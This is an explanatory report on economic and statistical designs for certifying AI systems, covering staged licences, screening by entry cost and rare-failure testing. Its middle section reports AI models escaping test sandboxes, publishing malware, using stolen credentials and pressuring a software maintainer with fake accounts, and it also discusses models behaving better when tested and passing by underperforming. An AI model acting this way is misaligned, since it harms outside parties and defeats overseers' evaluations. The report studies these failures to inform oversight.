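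In the earlier example of a hypothetical AI developer with a $2 million assessment and a $5 billion release, the certifier could allow a limited release worth $10 million once the score reaches 10. This uses up $1 million ($10 million/10) of the $2 million that an unsafe developer may expect to earn. The general release is worth a further $4.99 billion, so the second milestone must be a score of at least 4,990 to stay within the remaining $1 million.

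| Stage | Further earnings | Score needed | Most an unsafe developer can expect | Scenarios needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | $10 million | 10 | $1 million | 25 |
| General release | $4.99 billion | 4,990 | $1 million | 90 |

A safe system that makes an error in 1% of scenarios would need about 33 scenarios on average to reach the first milestone and 120 to reach the second. Each error divides the score by 10, which takes about 25 correct scenarios to make up.

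Without the limited release, the certifier could allow the general release at a score of 2,500, which takes 83 scenarios with no errors. Adding the early stage doubles the required score but takes only seven more scenarios, because the score grows exponentially. This ignores anything the certifier learns from the limited release. Bates and colleagues similarly find that a good drug can often earn its full market value after a modest increase in the number of trial patients.

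The certifier can also choose how much to offer early. In one simulation, Chugg and colleagues set milestones at scores of 2, 4 and 8. If the certifier spends 80% of C on the first milestone and 10% on each of the others, the rewards are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.8 times the entry cost. If it spends 80% on the last milestone instead, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 6.4 times the entry cost. This raises the total a developer can earn from 2.8 to 7 times the entry cost, but the developer has to wait for most of it. The second schedule seems better suited to dangerous systems, although an impatient developer may find it less attractive.

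In this model, the developer pays once at the start and can continue testing indefinitely. Bates and colleagues also describe a version in which the developer pays separately for each of several stages, with the number of stages fixed in advance. That version may be more realistic if later AI tests cost much more than early ones.

### Which requirements a licence can enforce

Some safety requirements are hard to enforce with any licence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can see only an AI system's outputs. The paper describes each system by the probability distribution of the evidence it produces, and a requirement divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones.

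The regulator wants its menu of licences to have two properties. Obedience means that a non-compliant developer can't expect to earn more than the entry cost from any licence. Feasibility means that every compliant developer can find a licence from which it expects to earn more than the entry cost. If both hold, all compliant developers enter the market and all non-compliant ones stay out, which Singh and colleagues call the perfect market outcome.

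They prove that a menu can achieve this if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the threshold fails.

A simple requirement can break the first condition. Suppose a system must score more than 80% on each of two tasks, and each test item belongs to one task or the other. A developer has two models that both fail, but it can pick one at random for each item.

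| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | No |
| Even mixture of A and B | 82.5% | 82.5% | Yes |

Suppose the licence depends on the result of one test item. The mixture's expected earnings are then the average of Model A's and Model B's. If neither model can expect to earn more than C, the mixture can't either, even though it is compliant. Any licence that makes the mixture profitable must therefore make at least one of the two failing models profitable too, so the regulator has to give up either obedience or feasibility.

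Checklists have the same problem. A system fails a checklist if it fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets of systems that fail each item. Each of these sets may be convex, but their union usually is not. A regulator might therefore be able to enforce every item separately but not the whole list. Singh and colleagues find the same difficulty with requirements on a system's accuracy for its worst-served group of users.

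One remedy is to regulate the convex hull, which means treating every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. In the example, a system that scores 100% on one task and 80% on the other narrowly fails. Mixing it equally with a system that has the reverse scores gives 90% on both tasks, so that mixture must also fail. The requirement effectively becomes an average of more than 90% across the two tasks. A system that scores 89% on both would then fail, although it comfortably meets the original standard.

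Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a required weighted average, because a mixture of systems that each score below that average can never reach it. But the regulator would have to choose the threshold carefully, because if it were 80%, a system could pass by scoring 100% on one task and 61% on the other.

Whether the mixture should pass depends on the tasks. If they involve spotting two kinds of tumour, patients get 82.5% accuracy on both. But if they involve refusing to help with two kinds of attack, an attacker can repeat a request until the weaker model answers it, so the mixture has the weaknesses of both models.

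A regulator that can test the same system many times has more options than the example suggests. It could keep a separate score for each task and base the licence on the lower score. Models A and B would still have no expected profit, since each fails one task, but the mixture could build up evidence on both tasks if it chose a model afresh for every item. Because 82.5% is so close to the threshold, even a score of 10 would typically take more than 1,000 items per task. Ramdas finds a similar difference in a related problem, where two independent observations allow contracts that one does not.

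In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, a regulator banned three distributions over three possible outcomes: (35%, 35%, 30%), (35%, 30%, 35%) and (30%, 35%, 35%). A developer mixed them evenly, which made each outcome equally likely. A regulator that compared the evidence with each banned distribution separately granted the mixture a licence, while one that also banned mixtures did not. A developer could get around a list of banned systems this way, but this is a failure only if the regulator meant to ban mixtures.

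The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on different backgrounds. About 95% of the water birds in the training pictures appear on water, so a model can do well using the background alone. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another with a method that improves accuracy on the group classified least accurately, such as water birds on land. The entry cost was 15, and a developer could earn at most 250. After 300 samples to set up the test, the second model's licence grew to the full 250, while the ordinary model never earned back its 15. The regulator had an easy task because it built its non-compliant set from an ordinarily trained model mixed with random guesses, whereas an AI certifier would rarely know so precisely what an unsafe system looks like.

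The third experiment required the rates of favourable decisions for two groups to differ by less than 0.6. The regulator tested this by taking one person from each group and checking whether their decisions differed, which overstates the gap. With a true gap of 0.5, the decisions differ 58% of the time, which is so close to the limit of 0.6 that the developer would struggle to prove that it complies. Developers with this gap stayed out of the market even though they were compliant, and developers began to take part only when the gap was down to about 0.45.

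### Applying licences to AI

A certifier might find it hard to cap what an AI developer gains from a release. Bates and colleagues note that even the FDA does not cap drug companies' prices or profits. The certifier could limit the number of users or requests if the developer runs the model on its own servers. That limit would not hold if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone could copy them.

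A developer can also gain more than revenue from a release. In the two-stage example, suppose the limited release earns $10 million in sales and adds $1 billion to the company's market value. An unsafe developer with a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone would then expect to gain $101 million from a $2 million assessment. The same problem arises if the developer has non-financial reasons to release its system, such as getting ahead of a rival.

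The test results must also come from the system that customers will use. Ramdas assumes the certifier can verify the experiment, and calls strategic data manipulation "arguably impossible to handle". A system that behaved well only during tests could get through all 90 scenarios and qualify for general release.

Even a test conducted honestly may soon be out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the contracts and documentation of six AI providers and found that none promised in its contracts to keep a model unchanged. Four of the six use model names that they later redirect to newer models. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the same model's output.

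An e-process remains valid however long testing continues, so a certifier could keep testing after release. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses this property to design payments for AI services whose providers might secretly switch to a cheaper model. The payments depend on evidence about output quality, and the contract still works if customers can leave at any time. A similar scheme for safety would need evidence about dangerous behaviour, which customers may never see.

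Licences deter only developers who are fairly sure their systems are unsafe. Suppose that safe systems pass a test 80% of the time, unsafe ones pass 5% of the time, and the entry cost is 10% of the reward. A developer that thought its system was 93% likely to be unsafe would still expect a small profit from applying. Shi and colleagues point out that a decision to apply puts an upper limit on the applicant's own estimate of the chance that its product is bad, but in this example the limit is too high to be much use. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a menu of options that could reveal more. Each option has its own pass threshold, reward and cost, and an applicant's choice shows how confident it is.

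The e-value still offers some protection if an unsafe developer applies by mistake. In the two-stage example, its system has at most a 10% chance of reaching a limited release and a 1 in 4,990 chance of reaching a general one. But the certifier chose these figures to limit the developer's earnings, which the harm to other people could far exceed. If a limited release of an unsafe system would cause $1 billion of harm, each mistaken applicant could cause up to $100 million of harm on average, while expecting to earn at most $1 million from that stage.

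The certifier should therefore set milestones according to the possible harm as well as the developer's earnings. To keep the expected harm from the limited release below $1 million per unsafe applicant, it would have to require a score of 1,000 instead of 10, or 73 scenarios with no errors instead of 25. The total expected harm would still grow with the number of mistaken applicants. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) shows how to limit the share of a resource that goes to bad applicants when many compete for it, but bad applicants with a small share of a large market could still do a lot of damage.

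Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Ramdas shows that if a requirement concerns an average and individual outcomes can be arbitrarily extreme, a contract that deters every bad applicant can't guarantee any good one an expected profit. For example, a system that causes a disaster once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of completing a 1,000-use test without causing one. If that disaster could be arbitrarily bad, the system might be unsafe on average however well it did on the test. To offer safe developers a worthwhile licence, the certifier would have to assume some limit on how bad the disaster could be.

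## What developers do not know about their own systems

An inspection of a used car can reveal facts that even its owner didn't know, such as the exact wear on the tyres. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) therefore distinguishes between screening, in which a certifier brings out what the seller already knows, and acquiring information that nobody had before.

An entry cost screens out unsafe developers by deterring them from applying, so it depends on what they know about their own systems. A developer that mistakenly thinks its unsafe system is safe will apply just as the developer of a safe system would.

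### A menu of uninformative tests

In Celik and Strausz's model, a product has either high or low quality, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The seller has a private estimate, θ, of the chance that quality is high. The seller's type is therefore a belief, whereas the safe and unsafe types in earlier sections were facts about the system. A single certifier publishes a menu of tests, each with a fixed price. The seller picks a test, everyone sees the choice and the result, and the seller then makes the buyer an offer.

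In their main example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. To the buyer, x units of a low-quality product are worth −(1 − x)² and x units of a high-quality one are worth 1 − (2 − x)². A buyer who thinks quality is high with probability θ therefore values x units at

θ[1 − (2 − x)²] − (1 − θ)(1 − x)² = (x − 1)(1 + 2θ − x).

This is highest at x = 1 + θ, where it equals θ². The seller charges the buyer that amount, so its revenue is θ².

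Suppose the certifier sells a test that gives every product the same result, and offers it at every price from 0 to 1. Buyers assume that a seller who thinks its product has probability θ of being good pays θ². A seller that pays 0.25 convinces buyers that the probability is 50%, and earns 0.25 from them. One that pays 0.64 convinces them that it is 80%, and earns 0.64. Sellers break even whatever they pay, so they have no reason to misstate their beliefs. If each seller pays the price meant for it, buyers learn exactly how confident it is, even though the certifier has examined nothing.

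A seller that only breaks even by being honest has little reason to be honest. The certifier can strengthen that reason by adding a small chance of a real test to each item, with a higher chance for more expensive items. More confident sellers value that chance more, so each seller does best by choosing the item meant for it.

The table compares this menu with two alternatives.

| What the certifier sells | Certifier's profit | Total gain from trade |
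|---|---|---|
| An uninformative test at a single price | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Uninformative tests at many prices | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A perfect test, priced so that every seller takes it | 0 | 1/2 |

A perfect test creates the most value because it lets buyers choose the right quantity every time. But a seller that is almost sure its product is bad would pay almost nothing for such a test, so the certifier can't charge for it and still attract every seller.

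Celik and Strausz prove that a monopoly certifier can always maximise its profit with a menu that reveals every seller's belief, but that this menu gives some sellers an imperfect test. If the certifier offered doubtful sellers a more informative test, confident sellers would want it too, because they are more likely to do well on it. The certifier would then have to leave confident sellers more profit to keep them from switching.

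In the example, the most profitable menu provides no new information. When information is worth more, the certifier does provide some, but it gives the least to the least confident sellers. If revenue is θ³ instead of θ², Celik and Strausz's formulas imply that sellers that are at least 75% confident get a perfect test. A seller that is 60% confident gets a test that a bad product passes 37.5% of the time, and a seller that is 30% confident gets one that a bad product passes 64% of the time. A safety certifier that behaved like this would give the easiest tests to the developers least confident in their systems.

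Celik and Strausz suggest that regulators could set minimum standards for tests, although this may discourage sellers with low confidence from applying. That might be acceptable for a safety certificate, since developers with low confidence are the most likely to have unsafe systems.

Several of the model's assumptions may fail for AI safety. The most important is that buyers bear the consequences of poor quality, so they pay more when they think quality is high. If an unsafe system mainly harms strangers, buyers may pay the same whatever they believe about its safety. Every developer would then choose the cheapest item on the menu, and the certifier would learn nothing from the choice. The shortage of new information would also be more harmful than the model implies, because the model counts only gains to the people trading and not harm to third parties.

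The model also assumes that testing costs the certifier nothing, which is far from true of AI, and that the certifier can't charge more for a favourable result. In the model, a certifier that could charge only for favourable results would provide perfect tests and collect the whole gain. In practice, a certifier paid only when systems pass would have an obvious incentive to pass them.

### Confident developers of unsafe systems

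Screening has a further weakness when the product is a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that its makers wrote and can read. The argument has four steps:

1. An entry cost sorts developers by how likely they think they are to pass.
2. That estimate depends on what a developer believes about its system, which may differ from how the system behaves.
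3. Beliefs about a learned system can be badly wrong, because its developer can't work out from the training data what it will do in every new situation.
4. A developer that wrongly trusts an unsafe system will therefore apply in good faith, at any cost that an equally confident developer of a safe system would accept.

For example, suppose the earlier pool of 40 safe and 60 unsafe developers faces a test that passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and applying costs 30% of the certificate's value. A developer that knows its system is unsafe does not apply, because it has only a 20% chance of passing. But a developer that is 90% sure its system is safe puts its chance of passing at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, so it applies. The table shows how the results change with the unsafe developers' beliefs, assuming that all 40 safe ones apply.

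| What the 60 unsafe developers believe | Unsafe applicants | Wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|
| All know that their systems are unsafe | 0 | 0 of 36 |
| 45 are 90% sure that their systems are safe, and 15 know they are unsafe | 45 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| All are 90% sure that their systems are safe | 60 | 12 of 48 (25%) |

In the last row, the entry cost deters nobody. Raising it wouldn't help if the safe developers are also 90% sure their systems are safe, because both groups would stop applying at the same point, when the cost reached 83% of the certificate's value. A penalty for failing wouldn't separate them either, because both groups expect a 17% chance of failing. Only the test can distinguish them. If the certifier cut the false-pass rate from 20% to 2%, the 45 mistaken developers in the second row would get about one certificate in total instead of nine.

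Screening can work well even when developers are uncertain, as long as their confidence is accurate on average. If developers who felt 90% sure were right 90% of the time, only four or five unsafe developers would apply alongside the 40 safe ones. Even with the original test, about 2.4% of certificates would be wrong. Celik and Strausz assume this kind of accuracy, so 80% of their sellers with a θ of 0.8 have good products. How far a certifier can rely on screening therefore depends on how well AI developers can predict their systems' behavior.

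### Systems that surprised their developers

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew the connection was open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

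In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a website where programmers share and download Python code. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic had misjudged the model as well as the network. It wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity test that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and also had no permitted solution. When it later simulated such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that the true rate is probably lower, because its automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every such run, the model also seemed to believe that at least part of the situation was fake.

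Anthropic did not start looking for incidents until OpenAI disclosed a similar one on July 21. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation.

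Anthropic had the transcripts of the incidents but still changed its mind about what had happened. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

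An outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found another case when it gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in other providers' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad.

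These incidents show that a well-resourced developer can test a model extensively, release it, and still be wrong about something a certifier would want to know. They don't show that the models would have failed any particular safety requirement. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it puts on its public models, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It had also seen milder versions before, so the main surprise was how severe the behaviour could be. The incidents also don't show how often developers are wrong, since nobody keeps a public list of the predictions that turned out right.

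### What developers do know

Developers still know a great deal about their systems that outsiders don't. Anthropic, for example, trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

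A certifier that knew about this choice would have had good reason to test how Mythos 5 behaved when it couldn't complete a task. But an entry cost would not have revealed the choice, because Anthropic had the relevant facts without realising how much they mattered. The difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs, and the second version did about as well as an earlier model, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a failure.

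Reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, give an idea of how much evidence developers hold. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique, and sample data from earlier alignment assessments. A year later, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Yet researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

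An outsider with access to this evidence can also disagree with the developer. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

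A certifier should ask for the evidence itself rather than only infer the developer's opinion from its decision to apply. It could require applicants to hand over records of failed tests, past incidents and changes to safety training, then reach its own view. Celik and Strausz note that their model does not cover this case, because they assume the certifier can't check the seller's private information and can learn it only through the seller's choices.

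### Learning from a limited release

Some facts about a system are unknown even to its developer because nobody has yet used it in the conditions that would reveal them. Developers can learn more by first releasing the system to a limited number of people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this kind of beta testing in a two-period economic model. In the first period, the developer releases the system to everyone or only to some users. The more users it has, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer either releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

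Developers in this model skip beta testing too readily because they ignore most of the harm to other people and underestimate how large that harm will be.

Suppose a system is worth $10 to each user in a population of 1,000, and each user imposes an expected harm of h on every member of the population and on the developer. The total harm per user is 1,001h, so releasing the system to everyone immediately does society more harm than good once h exceeds about one cent. The developer can charge each user $10 and suffers only h per user, so it releases to everyone immediately unless h exceeds $10. When h is between one cent and $10, a beta test would be better for society, but the developer would skip it. This happens even if the developer estimates h correctly, and underestimating h widens the gap. A developer that suffers none of the harm never tests.

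When developers do run a beta test, they expose too many people because they underestimate the cost of including another user when weighing it against the value of the information. Under one version of the model's formula, a developer that overestimates this benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of two would enrol up to four times as many users as it should.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if they agreed with the regulator about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it still releases too early. An entry cost has the same weakness. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the expected harm, adjusted for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

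Guerreiro and colleagues find that a direct limit on users works better. If the risk is high enough, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period, looks at the results, and then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society whatever the developer believes. Staged licences also tie wider release to test results, but their milestones depend on what an unsafe developer could earn. Guerreiro and colleagues state that their beta test is meant to produce information that neither side had, not to sort developers by type.

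The result depends on several assumptions. The model assumes that the regulator's beliefs about risk are correct, but an overly fearful regulator would hold back useful systems. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version, also let developers choose how innovative to make their systems. Testing and approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because developers might choose the wrong level of innovation. Most importantly, the regulator must be able to reverse the first release. If it can't, as when a developer publishes a system's weights, it has to decide whether to approve the system using what it already knows.

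Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of a Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of beta testing. Evaluators also treat experience after release as evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

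Two months earlier, an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. This shows that a period with no reported incidents can mean that nobody has looked, though it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, since the incident was far from catastrophic and did not involve the public model. The first incidents that Anthropic disclosed affected three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A certifier that relies on a limited release should therefore require the developer to keep detailed logs and have someone search them. Even then, a small release may not include enough use for a rare failure to occur.

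## Why the cost of testing says little about a learned system's safety

A certifier worried about rare failures could run a longer and more expensive test, and a buyer might assume that any developer willing to pay for it has a safe system. Whether that follows depends on which cost the buyer has in mind. Three are easy to confuse:

- The running cost, R, pays for carrying out the test, including computing power, staff and time.
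- The passing cost, P, is what the developer of an unsafe system spends on changing it until it passes.
- The repair cost is what that developer would have to spend to make the system safe in real use.

Suppose for simplicity that a safe system passes as it is, and an unsafe one passes once its developer has paid P. If the certificate is worth V, safe developers apply and unsafe ones stay away when

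R ≤ V ≤ R + P.

This leaves room for V only if P is large. Raising R makes the certificate more expensive for everyone without widening the gap.

The cost of passing a test matters even when the certificate is so valuable that the cost deters no one. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion, repairing an unsafe system costs $300 million, and the test costs $2 million to run whether or not the system is repaired. If repair is the only way to pass, the developer will pay for it and the system will become safe. If the developer can pass by spending $5 million on changes that affect only the test results, it will do that instead and release an unsafe system with a certificate.

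### Safe and unsafe developers pay the same running cost

A test with 1,000 scenarios uses about as much computing power and staff time on a safe system as on an unsafe one. The test can still deter unsafe developers if they fail more often, because they have to pay for more attempts. In an earlier example, each attempt cost $10 million. Safe developers passed 80% of the time and spent an average of $12.5 million per certificate, while unsafe developers passed 5% of the time and spent an average of $200 million.

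But in that example, the unsafe developer's pass rate was fixed at 5%. If the developer could raise it to 80% by spending $1 million on preparation, a certificate would cost it $13.5 million, barely more than a safe developer pays. The $10 million bill deters unsafe developers only if preparation is expensive or doesn't work.

### Rebuilding a product and retraining a model

For many engineered products, the passing cost is close to the repair cost. To test a pressure vessel such as a boiler, an inspector can fill it with water and raise the pressure above the level it will face in use. If a wall is too thin or a weld is weak, the vessel deforms or leaks, and the maker has to use thicker metal or redo the weld. That repair also makes the vessel stronger in service, because the same metal holds the pressure there. The test covers lower pressures too, since a vessel that holds at 15 bar should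 also hold at 10. A car that crumples too far in a crash test also needs a different structure, which means new parts and tooling.

A developer can change how a trained model behaves without rebuilding it, by training it further on examples that resemble the test, adding instructions that the model receives before every conversation, or installing a filter that blocks requests like the ones in the test. If each training example cost $10 to write and use, 5,000 would cost $50,000. These changes need not affect how the model behaves in situations unlike the test. Situations also can't be ranked by difficulty the way physical tests can be ranked by pressure, so a model that refuses a cleverly disguised request might still comply with a blunt one in another language.

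Manufacturers also tune their products to tests, so the difference between those products and learned systems is partly one of degree. After US insurers introduced a crash test of the driver's-side front corner in 2012, some carmakers strengthened only that side. Those cars still protected their drivers better in real crashes, but a change that affects only a model's test answers might protect nobody.

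Cheap changes can also be real improvements. If training on 5,000 examples teaches a model to refuse every kind of dangerous request, then repair was cheap too. The problem arises only when passing the test costs less than repair, and the developer's spending doesn't show whether it does. To find out, the certifier has to test the model in situations the developer did not prepare for. Keeping the test secret helps because the developer must then prepare for a wide range of questions, which brings the cost of passing closer to the cost of repair. This protection weakens each time the certifier reuses the test.

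Mittal starts from the opposite premise, that passing a genuine test costs more for an AI agent that lacks the capability being tested. If keeping up a false claim costs an unreliable agent more than it gains, the agent has no reason to make one. Mittal offers no measurements, but the premise is reasonable for capabilities. A model that can't summarise contracts will struggle with a fresh set of them until its developer makes it better at the task.

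The premise is much weaker when safety depends on a system refusing to do things. A model that would help someone build a weapon is usually also able to refuse, so its developer doesn't need to give it a new skill for it to pass. If a test requires that a system be unable to do something dangerous, the system can pass by performing badly. The cost of passing may therefore be a good way to screen systems that diagnose tumours or drive cars, but a poor way to screen a chatbot for what it might help people do.

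### How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

A certifier could also run so many varied trials that an unsafe system would almost certainly fail at least one. If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If the certifier allows one failure, the test takes about 4.7 million trials.

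The 95% confidence level means that a system failing once in a million uses would complete 3 million trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. The table shows this probability for systems with other failure rates. The 95% is not the chance that a certified system is safe, which also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe systems submitted.

| True failure rate | Below one in a million? | Chance of passing |
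|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | No | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1 million | No (just) | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | Yes | 22% |
| 1 in 10 million | Yes | 74% |
| 1 in 28 million | Yes | 90% |

The test is very good at stopping systems that are far too dangerous, but it also often fails safe ones. A system twice as reliable as required fails 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must be about 28 times as reliable as required.

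Aircraft software raised this problem long before AI did. A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software.

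AI services can reach large numbers of uses much faster. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a failure rate of one in a million means about 2,500 failures a day. Showing that failures would average less than one a day would take 7.5 billion trials without a failure, which is equivalent to three days of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

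### What 3 million trials would cost

If each trial costs $1, 3 million trials cost $3 million. That price per trial might be realistic when a model answers one question and another model grades the answer. Trials that involve long tasks cost much more.

A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. The network has no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

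Three million trials at $168 each would cost about $504 million. They would take about 5,300 years if the certifier ran them one after another, or about six months if it ran 10,000 at a time.

Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a network with its cyber safeguards switched off, not how often it would do so when it shouldn't. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so it would have passed a requirement that a model be unable to break in. But a test for rare misbehaviour during long tasks would need runs of a similar length, so $168 is a reasonable guide to what each run might cost.

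Three million trials with no failures put the same limit on a system's failure rate whether they cost $3 million or $504 million. The price does affect who applies. For a release worth $5 billion, the cheap test costs 0.06% of the certificate's value and the expensive one about 10%. A system just on the unsafe side of the requirement passes about 5% of the time, so the expensive test would deter its developer and the cheap one would not.

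### Assumptions behind the rule of three

The rule applies only if the trials are independent. Suppose a certifier writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times. If the model nearly always behaves the same way each time a scenario is repeated, the certifier learns little more than it would from 3,000 trials, and the upper bound is about one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. Slightly rewording the scenarios would not help much if the model treats the versions alike.

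The trials must also represent how people will use the system. For example, suppose that 1% of real conversations are in a language that the test leaves out, and the system fails once in 1,000 of them. Even if it never fails in any other language, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit. No number of trials in the other languages would reveal this. Representative trials are especially hard to design when people are trying to cause failures, because they will look for situations the certifier missed. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would also make the trials unrepresentative.

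A model's behavior can depend on the instructions it is given. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, covering different kinds of work and different personalities. They wanted to predict whether any would lead the model to choose options that increased its power or kept it from going offline. A certifier that tests a model under only one set of instructions leaves its behavior under the others untested.

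Testing also depends on detecting the failures. If an automated grader misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, so the certifier needs 6 million trials instead of 3 million. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have to check about 300 false alarms for every 3 million trials. The results also apply only to the tested system, so strictly speaking, the count has to restart from zero after an update.

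### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. Jones and colleagues note that a typical test uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed AI models process billions a day. Testers ordinarily record only whether each answer was harmful, but a query that produced a harmless answer might produce a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's probability of producing a harmful answer and study how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

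Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
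| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

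These forecasts could warn a developer about a problem before release, but they would be a weak basis for a certificate. An error of a factor of ten is large when the certifier has to decide whether a system is above or below a limit. The deployments in the experiments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

The savings also depend on what the researchers measured. They could quickly calculate a model's probability of producing one particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas. To find out whether a model would give useful instructions in any wording, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each query. They did this for 10,000 queries, so they sampled at least a million answers.

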